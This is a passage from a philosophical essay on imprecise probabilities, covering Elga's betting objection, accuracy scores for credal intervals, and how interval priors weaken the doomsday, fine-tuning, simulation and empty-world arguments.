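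Elga considers three other proposals. The first is that when you refuse A, your credence in H narrows to between 0.6 and 0.8, so you will accept B. But you have learned nothing about H, and Elga compares you to someone who becomes confident that it will rain because they chose to put on a poncho. The second is that when you refuse A, you also form a plan to accept B. The third is that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga answers the second and third by imagining Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences for her whether she has just refused A or was never offered it. He concludes that if she may refuse B in one situation, she may refuse it in the other.

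The worst-case rule gives a better result if the person looks ahead. Suppose their interval is 0 to 1 and they have already accepted A. Accepting B as well guarantees $5, whereas refusing it leaves them with a bet that could lose $10, so they will accept. If they have instead refused A, B on its own could lose $10, so they will refuse it. At the first offer, they can predict that accepting A will lead to $5 and refusing it will lead to nothing, so they accept A and then B.

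This answer survives the argument about Sally, because her attitude to B changes only if she already holds A, and in that case accepting B has different consequences. Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* defends the worst-case rule against Elga, and Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also argues that Elga has not established his conclusion. Elga accepted a correction on this point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). But the worst-case chooser depends more on looking ahead than a precise person does. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in H will refuse A and accept B whether or not they know that B is coming. The worst-case chooser would refuse A on its own and accepts it only because B will follow. They must also accept the rule's other consequences, such as refusing to pay a cent for the million-dollar ticket.

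Looking ahead doesn't help people who use maximality or E-admissibility, since they are still permitted to refuse B after refusing A. If they had to choose a complete plan at the start, both rules would reject "refuse both", because "accept both" is always $5 better, so the difficulty arises only because they choose one step at a time. Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, and Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele agree. Sarah Moss compares the situation to a moral dilemma, in which a person may act on one view and then change their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Elga's argument would work equally well against the idea that some goods, such as two very different careers, can't be compared, and that this conclusion seems too strong.

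Elga's only argument for his premise is to ask readers to imagine someone who refuses both bets. That person does look foolish if they notice the certain $5 and let it go. But a theory that permits each refusal also permits them to accept both bets, without changing any of their opinions. It just doesn't count them as irrational if they refuse both. People still disagree about whether this is a serious defect. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum that links to Elga's paper, strongly endorses the paper's conclusion.

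### Can an interval be accurate?

The remaining objection concerns accuracy rather than bets. We can judge a precise credence by how close it is to the truth. One standard measure of inaccuracy, the *Brier score*, squares the difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. A credence of 0.8 has an inaccuracy of (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the proposition is true, and 0.64 if it is false.

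This measure doesn't reward people for misreporting their opinions. If your credence is 0.8, you expect an inaccuracy of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Switching to 0.5 would raise this to 0.25, and switching to 1 would raise it to 0.20. A score is *strictly proper* if anyone with a precise credence expects it to score better than any alternative. Joyce used scores in 1998 to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability, because for any that don't, some alternative that does is never less accurate and is sometimes more accurate.

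This approach is hard to extend to intervals. Suppose we measure the inaccuracy of the interval from 0 to 1 for "red" with a single number, c. The interval treats "red" and "not red" alike, so c should be the same whatever the colour of the marble. A precise credence of 1/2 has an inaccuracy of 0.25 either way, and c could be less than, equal to or greater than that.

- If c is more than 0.25, the credence of 1/2 is more accurate than the interval whatever happens, so nobody who cares about accuracy should have the interval.
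- If c is less than 0.25, the interval is always more accurate than 1/2, so even a person who knows that a coin is fair should give up their credence of 1/2 in heads.
- If c is exactly 0.25, the two are always equally accurate, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer the interval.

The same possibilities arise for narrower intervals, with other precise credences in place of 1/2, so this objection applies to all imprecise credences. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, generalise a theorem of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that no strictly proper score exists for imprecise credences. They conclude that Joyce must give up either his view that accuracy is what makes credences rational or his view that credences may be imprecise. Miriam Schoenfield argues similarly that, if accuracy is all that matters and scores meet certain conditions, rationality neither requires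 nor permits imprecise credences.

Defenders have responded by changing the standard. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler themselves propose a weaker property that a score for imprecise credences can have. Others, including Jennifer Carr and Jason Konek, have looked for other ways to measure the accuracy of a credal set. The obvious ways don't work for vacuous probabilities. Scoring a set by its most accurate member always gives the vacuous set a perfect score, because that set includes a function that is certain of the truth. Scoring by the least accurate member always gives it the worst possible score.

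A defender can instead deny that accuracy is all that makes a credence rational. Walley based his case on betting and on fitting opinions to the evidence, so the theorem doesn't contradict his theory. His range of dates for Aristotle's life is not an inaccurate guess at a single year, and it would be odd to tell a historian to name the middle year because a single year would score better. But a historian who says only that Aristotle was born at some time has told us nothing about when, and we learn just as little about red from the interval from 0 to 1.

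## What happens to philosophical arguments that rely on equal probabilities?

Philosophers and physicists have used equal probabilities to argue that humanity will end soon, that the universe needs a designer, that we probably live in a computer simulation, and that something was almost bound to exist. If we should represent ignorance with an interval instead of a single number, all of these arguments become weaker. How much weaker depends on the width of the interval and on where the argument uses equal probabilities.

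Suppose some evidence is R times as probable if a hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then turns a prior of p into a posterior of

Rp / (Rp + 1 − p).

To update an interval, we apply this formula to every function in the credal set. The posterior rises with p, so we only need to work out the two ends. If the interval is 0.1 to 0.9 and R is 10, the lower end becomes 1/1.9, or 0.53, and the upper end becomes 9/9.1, or 0.99.

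| Prior interval | Posterior if R = 10 | Posterior if R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.99 | 0.991 to 0.9999 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.09 to 0.999 | 0.91 to 0.99999 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.01 to 0.9999 | 0.50 to 0.999999 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The last row stays the same unless the evidence rules out the hypothesis or its denial, as with Rinard's green marbles. But the other rows show that strong evidence can persuade someone whose prior is very vague. A vague prior weakens an argument only to the degree that the argument's conclusion depends on a particular prior.

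An argument can also use equal probabilities to set R, and giving them up then weakens the argument more. If we can say only that R lies between 1 and 1,000, a prior interval of 0.1 to 0.9 becomes 0.1 to 0.9999. The lower end stays at 0.1 because the evidence is irrelevant under some probability functions in the set.

### The doomsday argument

According to the doomsday argument, humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect, because if vast numbers of people were yet to be born, we would be surprisingly early in the order of births. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* derives this conclusion from a few seemingly modest empirical premises and the *self-sampling assumption*, which is that each of us should reason as if we were randomly selected from all the observers in some reference class, such as all humans.

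*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* describes a calculation that many readers have taken to be the physicist Brandon Carter's argument. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever be born, and that each total has a prior probability of 1/2. We then learn that we are among the first 200 billion. This was certain if the total is 200 billion, but it had a probability of 1/1,000 if the total is 200 trillion and we were equally likely to occupy any place in the birth order. The smaller total therefore has a posterior probability of 1,000/1,001.

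This calculation uses the principle of indifference twice, once for the two totals and once for the places in the order of births. Replacing the prior of 1/2 with an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 makes little difference, because the smaller total still ends up with a probability of at least 0.991. It would end up less likely than not only if its prior were below 1/1,001.

The 1/1,000 matters much more. Suppose instead that we have no idea how probable it was that we would be among the first 200 billion people if 200 trillion will live. The interval for that probability is then 0 to 1, and the interval for the smaller total is 0.1 to 0.9 before the evidence and 0.1 to 1 after it. Our early place may therefore raise the probability of an early end or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it.

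We could also apply indifference to a list that includes possible observers as well as actual ones, as Olum proposes in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. The larger total then contains a thousand times as many people we might have been, which exactly offsets the 1/1,000, so the two totals remain equally probable. This removes the threat, but the same reasoning favours any theory on which more observers exist. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, quotes Dennis Dieks's objection that we could then become certain that the universe is infinite without making any observations. The smaller total therefore has a probability of 1,000/1,001 if we list only actual people and 1/2 if we include possible ones, and our ignorance gives us no reason to prefer either list.

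### Gott's version and a wider prior

The astrophysicist Richard Gott argued for a definite limit on how many people there will be. Let r be a person's place in the order of births and N the total number of people who will ever live.

1. Given N, every place is equally probable, so r has probability 1/N.
2. The prior for N is proportional to 1/N. A total between 1 billion and 10 billion people is then as probable as one between 10 billion and 100 billion, because the upper end of each range is ten times the lower end.
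3. Multiplying these gives a posterior density of r/N² for values of N above r.
4. The probability that N exceeds some number x is therefore r/x, so N has a 95% chance of being at most 20r.

Benétreau-Dupin keeps the first step and replaces the prior with a set of priors proportional to 1/N^γ, one for every γ (gamma) greater than 1. On each of these priors, the probability that N exceeds x is (r/x)^γ, so the 95% limit is r × 20^(1/γ). That is 4.5r when γ is 2, and it approaches 20r as γ approaches 1. He is therefore mistaken when he says that the limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so that the set as a whole makes no prediction. Every prior in the set predicts an end at least as early as Gott's does.

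His conclusion still holds for the larger set he describes in words, which includes every decreasing prior. Some of these priors stay almost flat up to a huge number M and then fall to zero. If the prior is flat up to M, the 95% limit is M^0.95 × r^0.05, which is about 6,300r when M is 10,000 times r and grows without bound as M does. For someone who admits all these priors, the probability interval for N exceeding 20r runs from 0 to 1, so Gott's prediction no longer follows.

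Whatever prior we start from, step 1 still makes our place in the order ten times as probable on a total of 200 billion as on a total of 2 trillion, so every function in the set shifts towards the smaller number. Benétreau-Dupin does not change this step because Gott's reasoning yields a prediction even if we assume that we are untypically early or late. But he considers only replacing one precise distribution over places with another. A set of distributions that disagree about where we are likely to be would not shift in any one direction.

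### Norton's complaint

In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) rejects the step that Benétreau-Dupin keeps. He considers a process that will last T years in all and has already lasted t. The doomsday argument gives t a probability density of 1/T, so a shorter T gets more support. But the density was meant to express only that, whatever T is, we are no more likely to find ourselves at one moment in the process than at any other. Any constant density would express that. The constant has to be 1/T, which is smaller for longer processes, because probabilities must add up to 1. Norton concludes that the prediction comes from additivity and not at all from our evidence about the process.

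Norton then tries the argument without additivity, using the theory in which every uncertain proposition has the same degree of support. Suppose we treat the evidence as only the fact that T is greater than t. Each value of T greater than t entails this evidence, so under his updating rule these values, which had equal support before, still have equal support. We have learned only that the process didn't end by t.

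Norton also argues that the Bayesian version's own assumptions undermine it, but his argument fails. We know nothing about the time scale, so the answer should not depend on whether we measure in days or years, and he says that this forces the posterior for T to be proportional to 1/T. Such a posterior has an infinite total, nearly all of it at arbitrarily late times. But changing the unit changes t as well as T. Gott's posterior, t/T², has a total of 1 and gives "T is more than 20 times t" a probability of 1/20 in both days and years.

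His point about clocks is stronger. To say that we are equally likely to find ourselves at any moment, we have to choose what to measure moments by, and the choice changes the result. Norton lists years, the volume of expanding space, people, people weighted by how long they live, and people together with some other primates. Suppose 100 billion people have been born over 200,000 years, and births continue at 130 million a year. If we spread our probability evenly over years, Gott's 95% limit on humanity's future is another 3.8 million years. If we spread it evenly over births, the limit is another 1.9 trillion births, which would take about 15,000 years.

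One argument for the list of births doesn't depend on any prior. If everyone who ever lives says that N is at most 20 times their own place in the order, 95% of them will be right, whatever N turns out to be. This is a better reason than having no idea when we might have been born. But it shows only how well the policy does across everyone who adopts it. The first 5% of people will all be wrong, and the argument was meant to establish whether we should regard ourselves as a random member of the whole group.

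### Fine-tuned constants

Physicists have found that life would be impossible if certain constants or initial conditions of the universe had been slightly different. In his London Review of Books essay *Why anything?*, Derek Parfit considers the objection that nobody can call these conditions improbable, since there is only one universe. He replies that physicists can keep the laws the same and work out in what proportion of the possible range a universe would contain stars, heavy elements and life. He reports an estimate that this proportion is less than one in a billion billion.

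To turn a proportion of a range into a probability, we have to choose a scale and treat equal parts of the range on that scale as equally probable. Suppose a constant could lie anywhere between 10⁻³⁶ and 1, and life requires it to be below 10⁻¹⁸. The chance of life is one in a billion billion if equal intervals of the constant are equally probable, but 1/2 if equal intervals of its logarithm are.

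In the argument for a designer, this small number is the probability of life if nobody designed the universe. If a designer would certainly have made life possible, R is a billion billion, and even a prior of one in a billion for a designer becomes a near-certainty, so the prior hardly affects the result. But if we replace the small number with the interval from 0 to 1, R may be as low as 1, and if the prior for a designer is 0.1 to 0.9, the lower end of the posterior is still 0.1. A physical theory could raise that lower end by setting an upper limit on the chance of life without a designer. If the limit were 1/1,000, for example, the lower end would rise to 0.991.

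Ranges without an upper limit cause a further problem. We can't give every interval of length 1 the same positive probability, because infinitely many of them would add up to more than 1. If we give each of them zero, any finite range that permits life also has probability zero, however wide it is. A constant that could be a trillion times larger and still permit life would then look as finely tuned as one that could not change in its twentieth decimal place.

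The alternative is to let the probabilities tail off, which adds opinions that no evidence supports. Norton imagines a constant with infinitely many possible values, two of which have priors of 0.00095 and 0.00005. After observations eliminate all the others, these two have posteriors of 0.95 and 0.05, although every observation fit both equally well. Someone who had also allowed the prior with these two numbers swapped would give each value a probability interval from 0.05 to 0.95.

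Norton blames such results on a confusion between having no evidence for something and having evidence against it. He compares two theories on which there are many universes with different values of Planck's constant. The first gives no information about the values, while the second includes a random process that spreads them widely. On the second theory, the constant in a given universe is unlikely to lie in a particular small interval, but on the first we can't say how likely that is.

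Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, illustrates the difference with Shakespeare. Someone who considers 20,000 word counts for *The Tempest* equally probable gives "16,633 words" a probability of 1/20,000. They might give a similarly small probability to "Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*". Only the second would surprise them if true. A precise Bayesian can reply that surprise also depends on whether a rival hypothesis predicted the result, and nobody had a theory that predicted 16,633. The fine-tuning argument, though, supplies a rival that predicts life, and the small probability then counts as strong evidence for that rival.

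The conclusion also depends on which hypotheses are compared. *Intriguing New Paper on the Evidential Problem of Evil* (exapologist, 2020) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Bernáth and Kodaj. They argue that fine-tuning can make a good God's existence virtually certain, despite the evil in the world, if the only alternative is that there is no creator. But a good God is no longer the best-supported hypothesis, they argue, when the comparison includes a morally indifferent creator.

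As an invented example, suppose the evil we observe has probability 1/1,000 if a good God exists and 1 otherwise, and that life has probability 1 with either a good or an indifferent creator and 10⁻¹⁸ without one. If the only hypotheses are a good God and no creator, and they start out equally probable, a good God is nearly certain. If we add an indifferent creator and give each hypothesis a prior of one third, the probability of a good God falls to about 1/1,000. With an interval prior, this result no longer depends on exact thirds, since the probability of a good God stays below 0.01 as long as the indifferent creator's prior is at least 0.1. But if that prior can be arbitrarily close to zero, a good God can again be nearly certain, so critics of the argument also need to assume something about the prior.

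### The energy of empty space

One use of equal probabilities in cosmology has a better basis. Existing theories suggest a value for the energy density of empty space about 120 orders of magnitude larger than the one astronomers observe. The physicist Steven Weinberg pointed out that observers could exist only if the value fell within a much smaller range. He treated all values in that range as equally probable, weighted each by the number of galaxies it would allow, and predicted a typical value. The median of such a prediction is only about 20 times the observed value.

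Benétreau-Dupin replaces the equal probabilities with a set of priors that favour different parts of the range, and counts evidence as supporting a theory only if the lowest posterior in the set is higher than the highest prior. With a suitable set, no observation can then support Weinberg's prediction. But this rule would block much ordinary learning. In the example of 0.1 to 0.9 and evidence with R = 10, every function gives the hypothesis a higher probability than before, yet the evidence doesn't count as support because the new lower end, 0.53, is below the old upper end, 0.9. Benétreau-Dupin admits that the rule is demanding, and says that with other rules the observation would support the theory less than it does with a single uniform prior.

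Weinberg had a reason besides ignorance for the equal probabilities. The range of values that allows observers is tiny compared with the scale on which theories lead us to expect the value to vary. A prior that changes smoothly on the larger scale will be almost flat over that range, so people with very different priors can agree about it. Some priors are not flat there. For example, a prior that is uniform over the logarithm of the value has a density 20 times higher at the observed value than at a value 20 times as large. The equal probabilities therefore depend on an assumption about smoothness, but we can examine that assumption, and many members of a credal set would satisfy it.

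### Dr Evil and his duplicate

The next argument concerns a person who knows what the world is like but not who they are in it. Dr Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, whose experiences are just like his. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) argues that he should then be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil. Elga's general principle is that one should give equal credence to any two *similar predicaments*, meaning positions in the same world whose occupants can't tell them apart by their experiences.

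The partition here is a list of the people in the story, which is better than a list of colours we made up ourselves, but the principle still needs a reason why the two people deserve equal credences. Elga argues for this with a thought experiment about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and duplicate him whatever the result. In a variant, they let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga says that whoever wakes has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so their credence in heads should still be 10%.

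This implies equal credences. Suppose that, when both wake, each should have credence a in being Al, whichever way the coin landed. "Heads, and I am Al" then has probability 0.1a, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has probability 0.9(1 − a). When only one wakes, these are the two remaining possibilities. The probability of heads is then 10% only if the second possibility is nine times as probable as the first, which requires a = 1/2.

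Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, denies that the person who wakes should keep a 10% credence in heads. He argues that having no reason to raise or lower a credence is not a reason to keep it. The person has learned that the coin landed heads if and only if they are Al. If they had no definite credence in being Al, they no longer have one in heads, just as White's painted coin lost its definite probability when someone wrote an uncertain proposition on it. If their interval for being Al was 0.2 to 0.8, their interval for heads becomes 0.03 to 0.31.

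Weatherson bases this on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player has good reasons to give each slot a particular probability, and so faces risk. Keynes's examples of uncertainty include the price of copper in twenty years. Weatherson thinks that we start out uncertain and need evidence before we can treat something as a risk. He can still treat similar people alike by giving "I am Dr Evil" and "I am the duplicate" the same probability interval, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or 0 to 1.

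Weatherson also finds a paradox in Elga's principle when the number of duplicates is infinite. Dr Evil has made infinitely many copies of a woman called Morgan, numbered from 0, and wipes each copy's memory every fifty years for ever. Morgan doesn't know her own number, L, or how many times he has wiped her memory, W. If she learned that L is 57, there would be 58 possible values of W no greater than L and infinitely many greater ones, so if all of these deserve equal credence, she should be certain that W is greater. If she learned instead that W is 68, there would be 68 possible values of L smaller than W and infinitely many at least as large, so she should be certain that W isn't greater. The same reasoning applies to any values of L and W, so she would reach opposite conclusions depending on which number she learned.

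Weatherson does not consider this argument decisive, because some probability theorists accept such results for infinite lists. The argument also has little bearing on a case with exactly two people.

In that case, the practical advice to Dr Evil doesn't depend on his probability of being the duplicate being exactly 1/2. Suppose someone will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders, and being tortured is ten times as bad as surrendering for nothing. Dr Evil should surrender if his probability of being the duplicate is above 1/10. If his interval is 0.2 to 0.8, he should surrender, because surrendering has the higher expected utility under every function in his credal set. If his interval is 0 to 1, fighting on has the higher expected utility under some functions, and Walley's rule permits either choice.

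### Are we in a simulation?

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three things is true: humanity is very likely to go extinct before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors, civilisations that could run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. The first two are claims about the future of technology, while the third relies on what Bostrom calls a bland principle of indifference. Under this principle, if a fraction x of all observers with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no information that our own experiences are more or less likely to be simulated than other people's, our credence in being simulated should be x.

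This differs from the bag of marbles because the fraction is supposed to be known. We are like someone who knows that 99 of the 100 marbles in a bag are blue and has one of the 100 in their closed hand, but doesn't know how it got there. Norton makes the same point with a pack of cards, where the ace of hearts doesn't have a probability of 1/52 until someone shuffles and deals. Bostrom agrees that nothing shuffled us, but says that the probabilities are epistemic. Norton replies that epistemic indifference justifies treating the observers equally, but not giving them additive probabilities.

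Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?*, tries four ways of making the principle exact. It can't apply to every property, because a person who knows they like spaghetti westerns should ignore how few other people do. It also can't apply to every property a person is unsure about. Suppose a woman called Rat knows that more than 90% of observers are simulated, and has just had an experience that almost nobody else has had. Weatherson calls someone a "suman" if they are a human who has had this experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Nearly all simulated people are therefore sumans, and so are more than 85% of all observers.

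If Rat applies the principle to both properties, her credence is above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a suman, so her credence that she is both must be above 0.75. Anyone who is both hasn't had the experience, so her credence that she has had it must be below 0.25, although she knows that she has. "Suman" is like Goodman's "grue", and we would like to say that "simulated" is a natural property and "suman" is not. Bostrom (2005) responds to this challenge from grue-like predicates in *The simulation argument*, a reply to Weatherson. But Weatherson thinks a property's naturalness counts against applying the principle to it. Evidence about emeralds is better evidence about whether they are all green than about whether they are all grue, so we might expect our experiences to bear on natural properties in particular.

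The most promising version of the principle applies before Rat has any experiences, and adds that her experiences are no more probable for a human than for a simulated person. Weatherson sees no reason to accept this addition. We may have no reason to think that her experiences favour either hypothesis, but that isn't a reason to think they favour neither. He also notes that some philosophers think a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from a simulated person who seems to see one. If they are right, Rat's evidence might rule out the possibility that she is simulated. He concludes that people can rationally be confident that they are human, but aren't rationally required to be.

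Rat's experiences might favour her being human to some unknown extent. If 99% of observers are simulated, and her experiences are between one and ten times as probable for a human as for a simulated observer, her probability of being simulated is between 0.91 and 0.99. If only one observer in a billion is human, her experiences would have to be about a billion times as probable for a human before she could doubt that she was simulated. So the argument still works if the probabilities are quite imprecise, but not if we refuse altogether to say how evidence bears on the question. If we do refuse, all that remains of Bostrom's third possibility is that almost all observers like us are simulated, which doesn't settle whether we are.

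Defenders are still working on this step. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas replaces the premise that simulated people greatly outnumber others with an easier-to-support premise about what we should expect. Thomas also tentatively answers Weatherson's worry about what evidence a person outside a simulation has.

### The empty world

Peter van Inwagen proposed an answer to the question of why anything exists in a symposium with E. J. Lowe (van Inwagen and Lowe, *Why Is There Anything at All?*). A *possible world* is a complete way that everything could have been. Van Inwagen's argument has four premises:

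1. some things exist (he means concrete things, not numbers);
2. if there is more than one possible world, there are infinitely many;
3. in at most one of them does nothing exist;
4. any two possible worlds are equally probable.

If there is only one possible world, it contains something, so it is impossible for nothing to exist. If there are infinitely many and all are equally probable, each has probability 0, including the empty one. In both cases the probability that nothing exists is 0. Van Inwagen compares the second case to a dart hitting one exact point on a board, which is possible but has probability 0. The world we live in also has probability 0 in that case, since by premise 4 it is no more probable than the empty one.

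Norton treats this argument as a plain case of turning neutrality into strong support. We have no evidence about which world is actual, so grouping infinitely many worlds under "something exists" gives that claim no more support than each world had on its own. If we had listed only two possibilities, "something" and "nothing", equal probabilities would have given each 1/2. If we instead give "something exists" an interval from 0 to 1, it is neither surprising nor unsurprising that anything exists.

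But van Inwagen based premise 4 on a general principle rather than on ignorance. The principle is that if nothing outside a system can influence it, all its complete states are equally probable. These probabilities are objective, and he thinks propositions have them whatever anyone knows. Reality as a whole is such a system, because nothing is outside it. He imagines a computer flying out of a black hole. We would think it about as likely to have a novel in Urdu on its disk as one in French, since nothing about the black hole favors either language.

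This reply moves the problem of partitions without solving it, as van Inwagen's own discussion shows. He notes that the black hole's indifference really applies to the computer's physical states, not its software states. One software state may correspond to many more physical states than another, in which case the two are not equally probable. Reality has no deeper level to appeal to, so we would already have to know which descriptions of it to count.

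His other example has the same weakness. In China in the 1960s, crowds made giant portraits of Chairman Mao by holding up red and white sheets. Van Inwagen says that if saboteurs mixed up the seats, a pure white display would be no more probable than any other exact pattern, although it is simpler. Mixing up the seats would leave the number of red sheets unchanged, so it is better to imagine each person choosing a colour by tossing a coin. The example is convincing because a random process determines the pattern, and there is no such process for possible worlds.

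Van Inwagen wrote that there was no doubt something wrong with his argument, and that he would like someone to tell him what. He worried that his principle might hold only for systems that, like the crowd, are made of the same basic objects in every state. An empty world has no objects, so the principle might not apply to it.

Imaguire (2021), in *Something Rather Than Nothing*, lists the equal probability of worlds and the premise that there is only one empty world among the main targets of recent critics. *The Probability of the Possible* (2014) finds a tension between two of the premises over what a completely specified world is. *Why is there something rather than nothing?* argues that two premises lack good support, and that the conclusion wouldn't answer van Inwagen's question even if true. That last objection seems fair, since an outcome's improbability doesn't explain what brought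 about the alternative.

### What defenders can say

Some equal probabilities are based on evidence of symmetry rather than a lack of evidence, and these shouldn't be replaced with intervals. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* describes an infinite cosmos in which someone tosses a fair coin for every civilisation when its population reaches 200 billion. The civilisation is ended at once if the coin lands heads, so the prior of 1/2 for an early end is a known chance. Norton accepts probabilities in cases like this, as well as for radioactive decay and small independent measurement errors. But the coin toss only affects how long a civilisation lasts, not which of its members we are. To have evidence of symmetry for that too, we would need something like a machine that assigned people to numbered rooms at random.

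Bostrom has a different defence of the self-sampling assumption, which Norton reports. In a large enough universe, every possible result of an experiment occurs somewhere by chance. A bad theory therefore predicts that someone will observe what we observe, just as a good one does. Bostrom argues that unless we treat ourselves as random observers, no observation could count against the bad theory. Norton answers that we need only ask how probable each theory makes the result of *our* experiment, which doesn't involve other observers. This seems right for a laboratory experiment, where the theory gives the probability of each result, but it is less clear how Norton's answer would help with a theory that specifies only the number of observers.

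The defenders' best reply is that a vacuous prior prevents their critics from drawing conclusions too. It blocks the doomsday argument, but a person who has it can't answer that humanity will probably last for millions of years, because that claim also gets the interval from 0 to 1. They also can't say that they are probably human, or that the constants of nature probably needed no designer. They can't even say that they probably aren't a brain in a vat, because a brain fed the same experiences by a computer couldn't tell the difference, so no experience could narrow the interval from 0 to 1. Most critics of these arguments want to keep some of those opinions.

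Benétreau-Dupin therefore recommends wide intervals that stop short of 0 and 1. His example is a set of three probability functions for three rival propositions. Each function gives 0.9 to a different proposition and 0.05 to the other two, so every proposition has the interval 0.05 to 0.9. If some evidence is ten times as probable on the first proposition as on either of the others, the first proposition's interval becomes 0.34 to 0.99. But like any set with lower limits above 0, this one depends on the list of rivals, so anyone who uses it needs to defend their choice of which hypotheses to take seriously.

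If we allow people that much opinion, the arguments fare differently. Dr Evil should still be careful, because any moderate interval leads to the same decision. The simulation argument keeps most of its force for someone who thinks their experiences give little evidence about whether they are simulated, provided simulated observers vastly outnumber others. Weinberg's prediction holds for the many priors that are smooth across a narrow range.

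The Doomsday argument, the argument from fine-tuning to a designer and the argument about the empty world do worse. Each takes its decisive number from a list of births, values of the constants or worlds, and we could replace that list with another that is equally justified. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help, since the list also determines how much weight the evidence gets. A physical theory of how the constants got their values would either support the argument for a designer or refute it, because we could use the theory to work out how probable a universe with life was in the first place.
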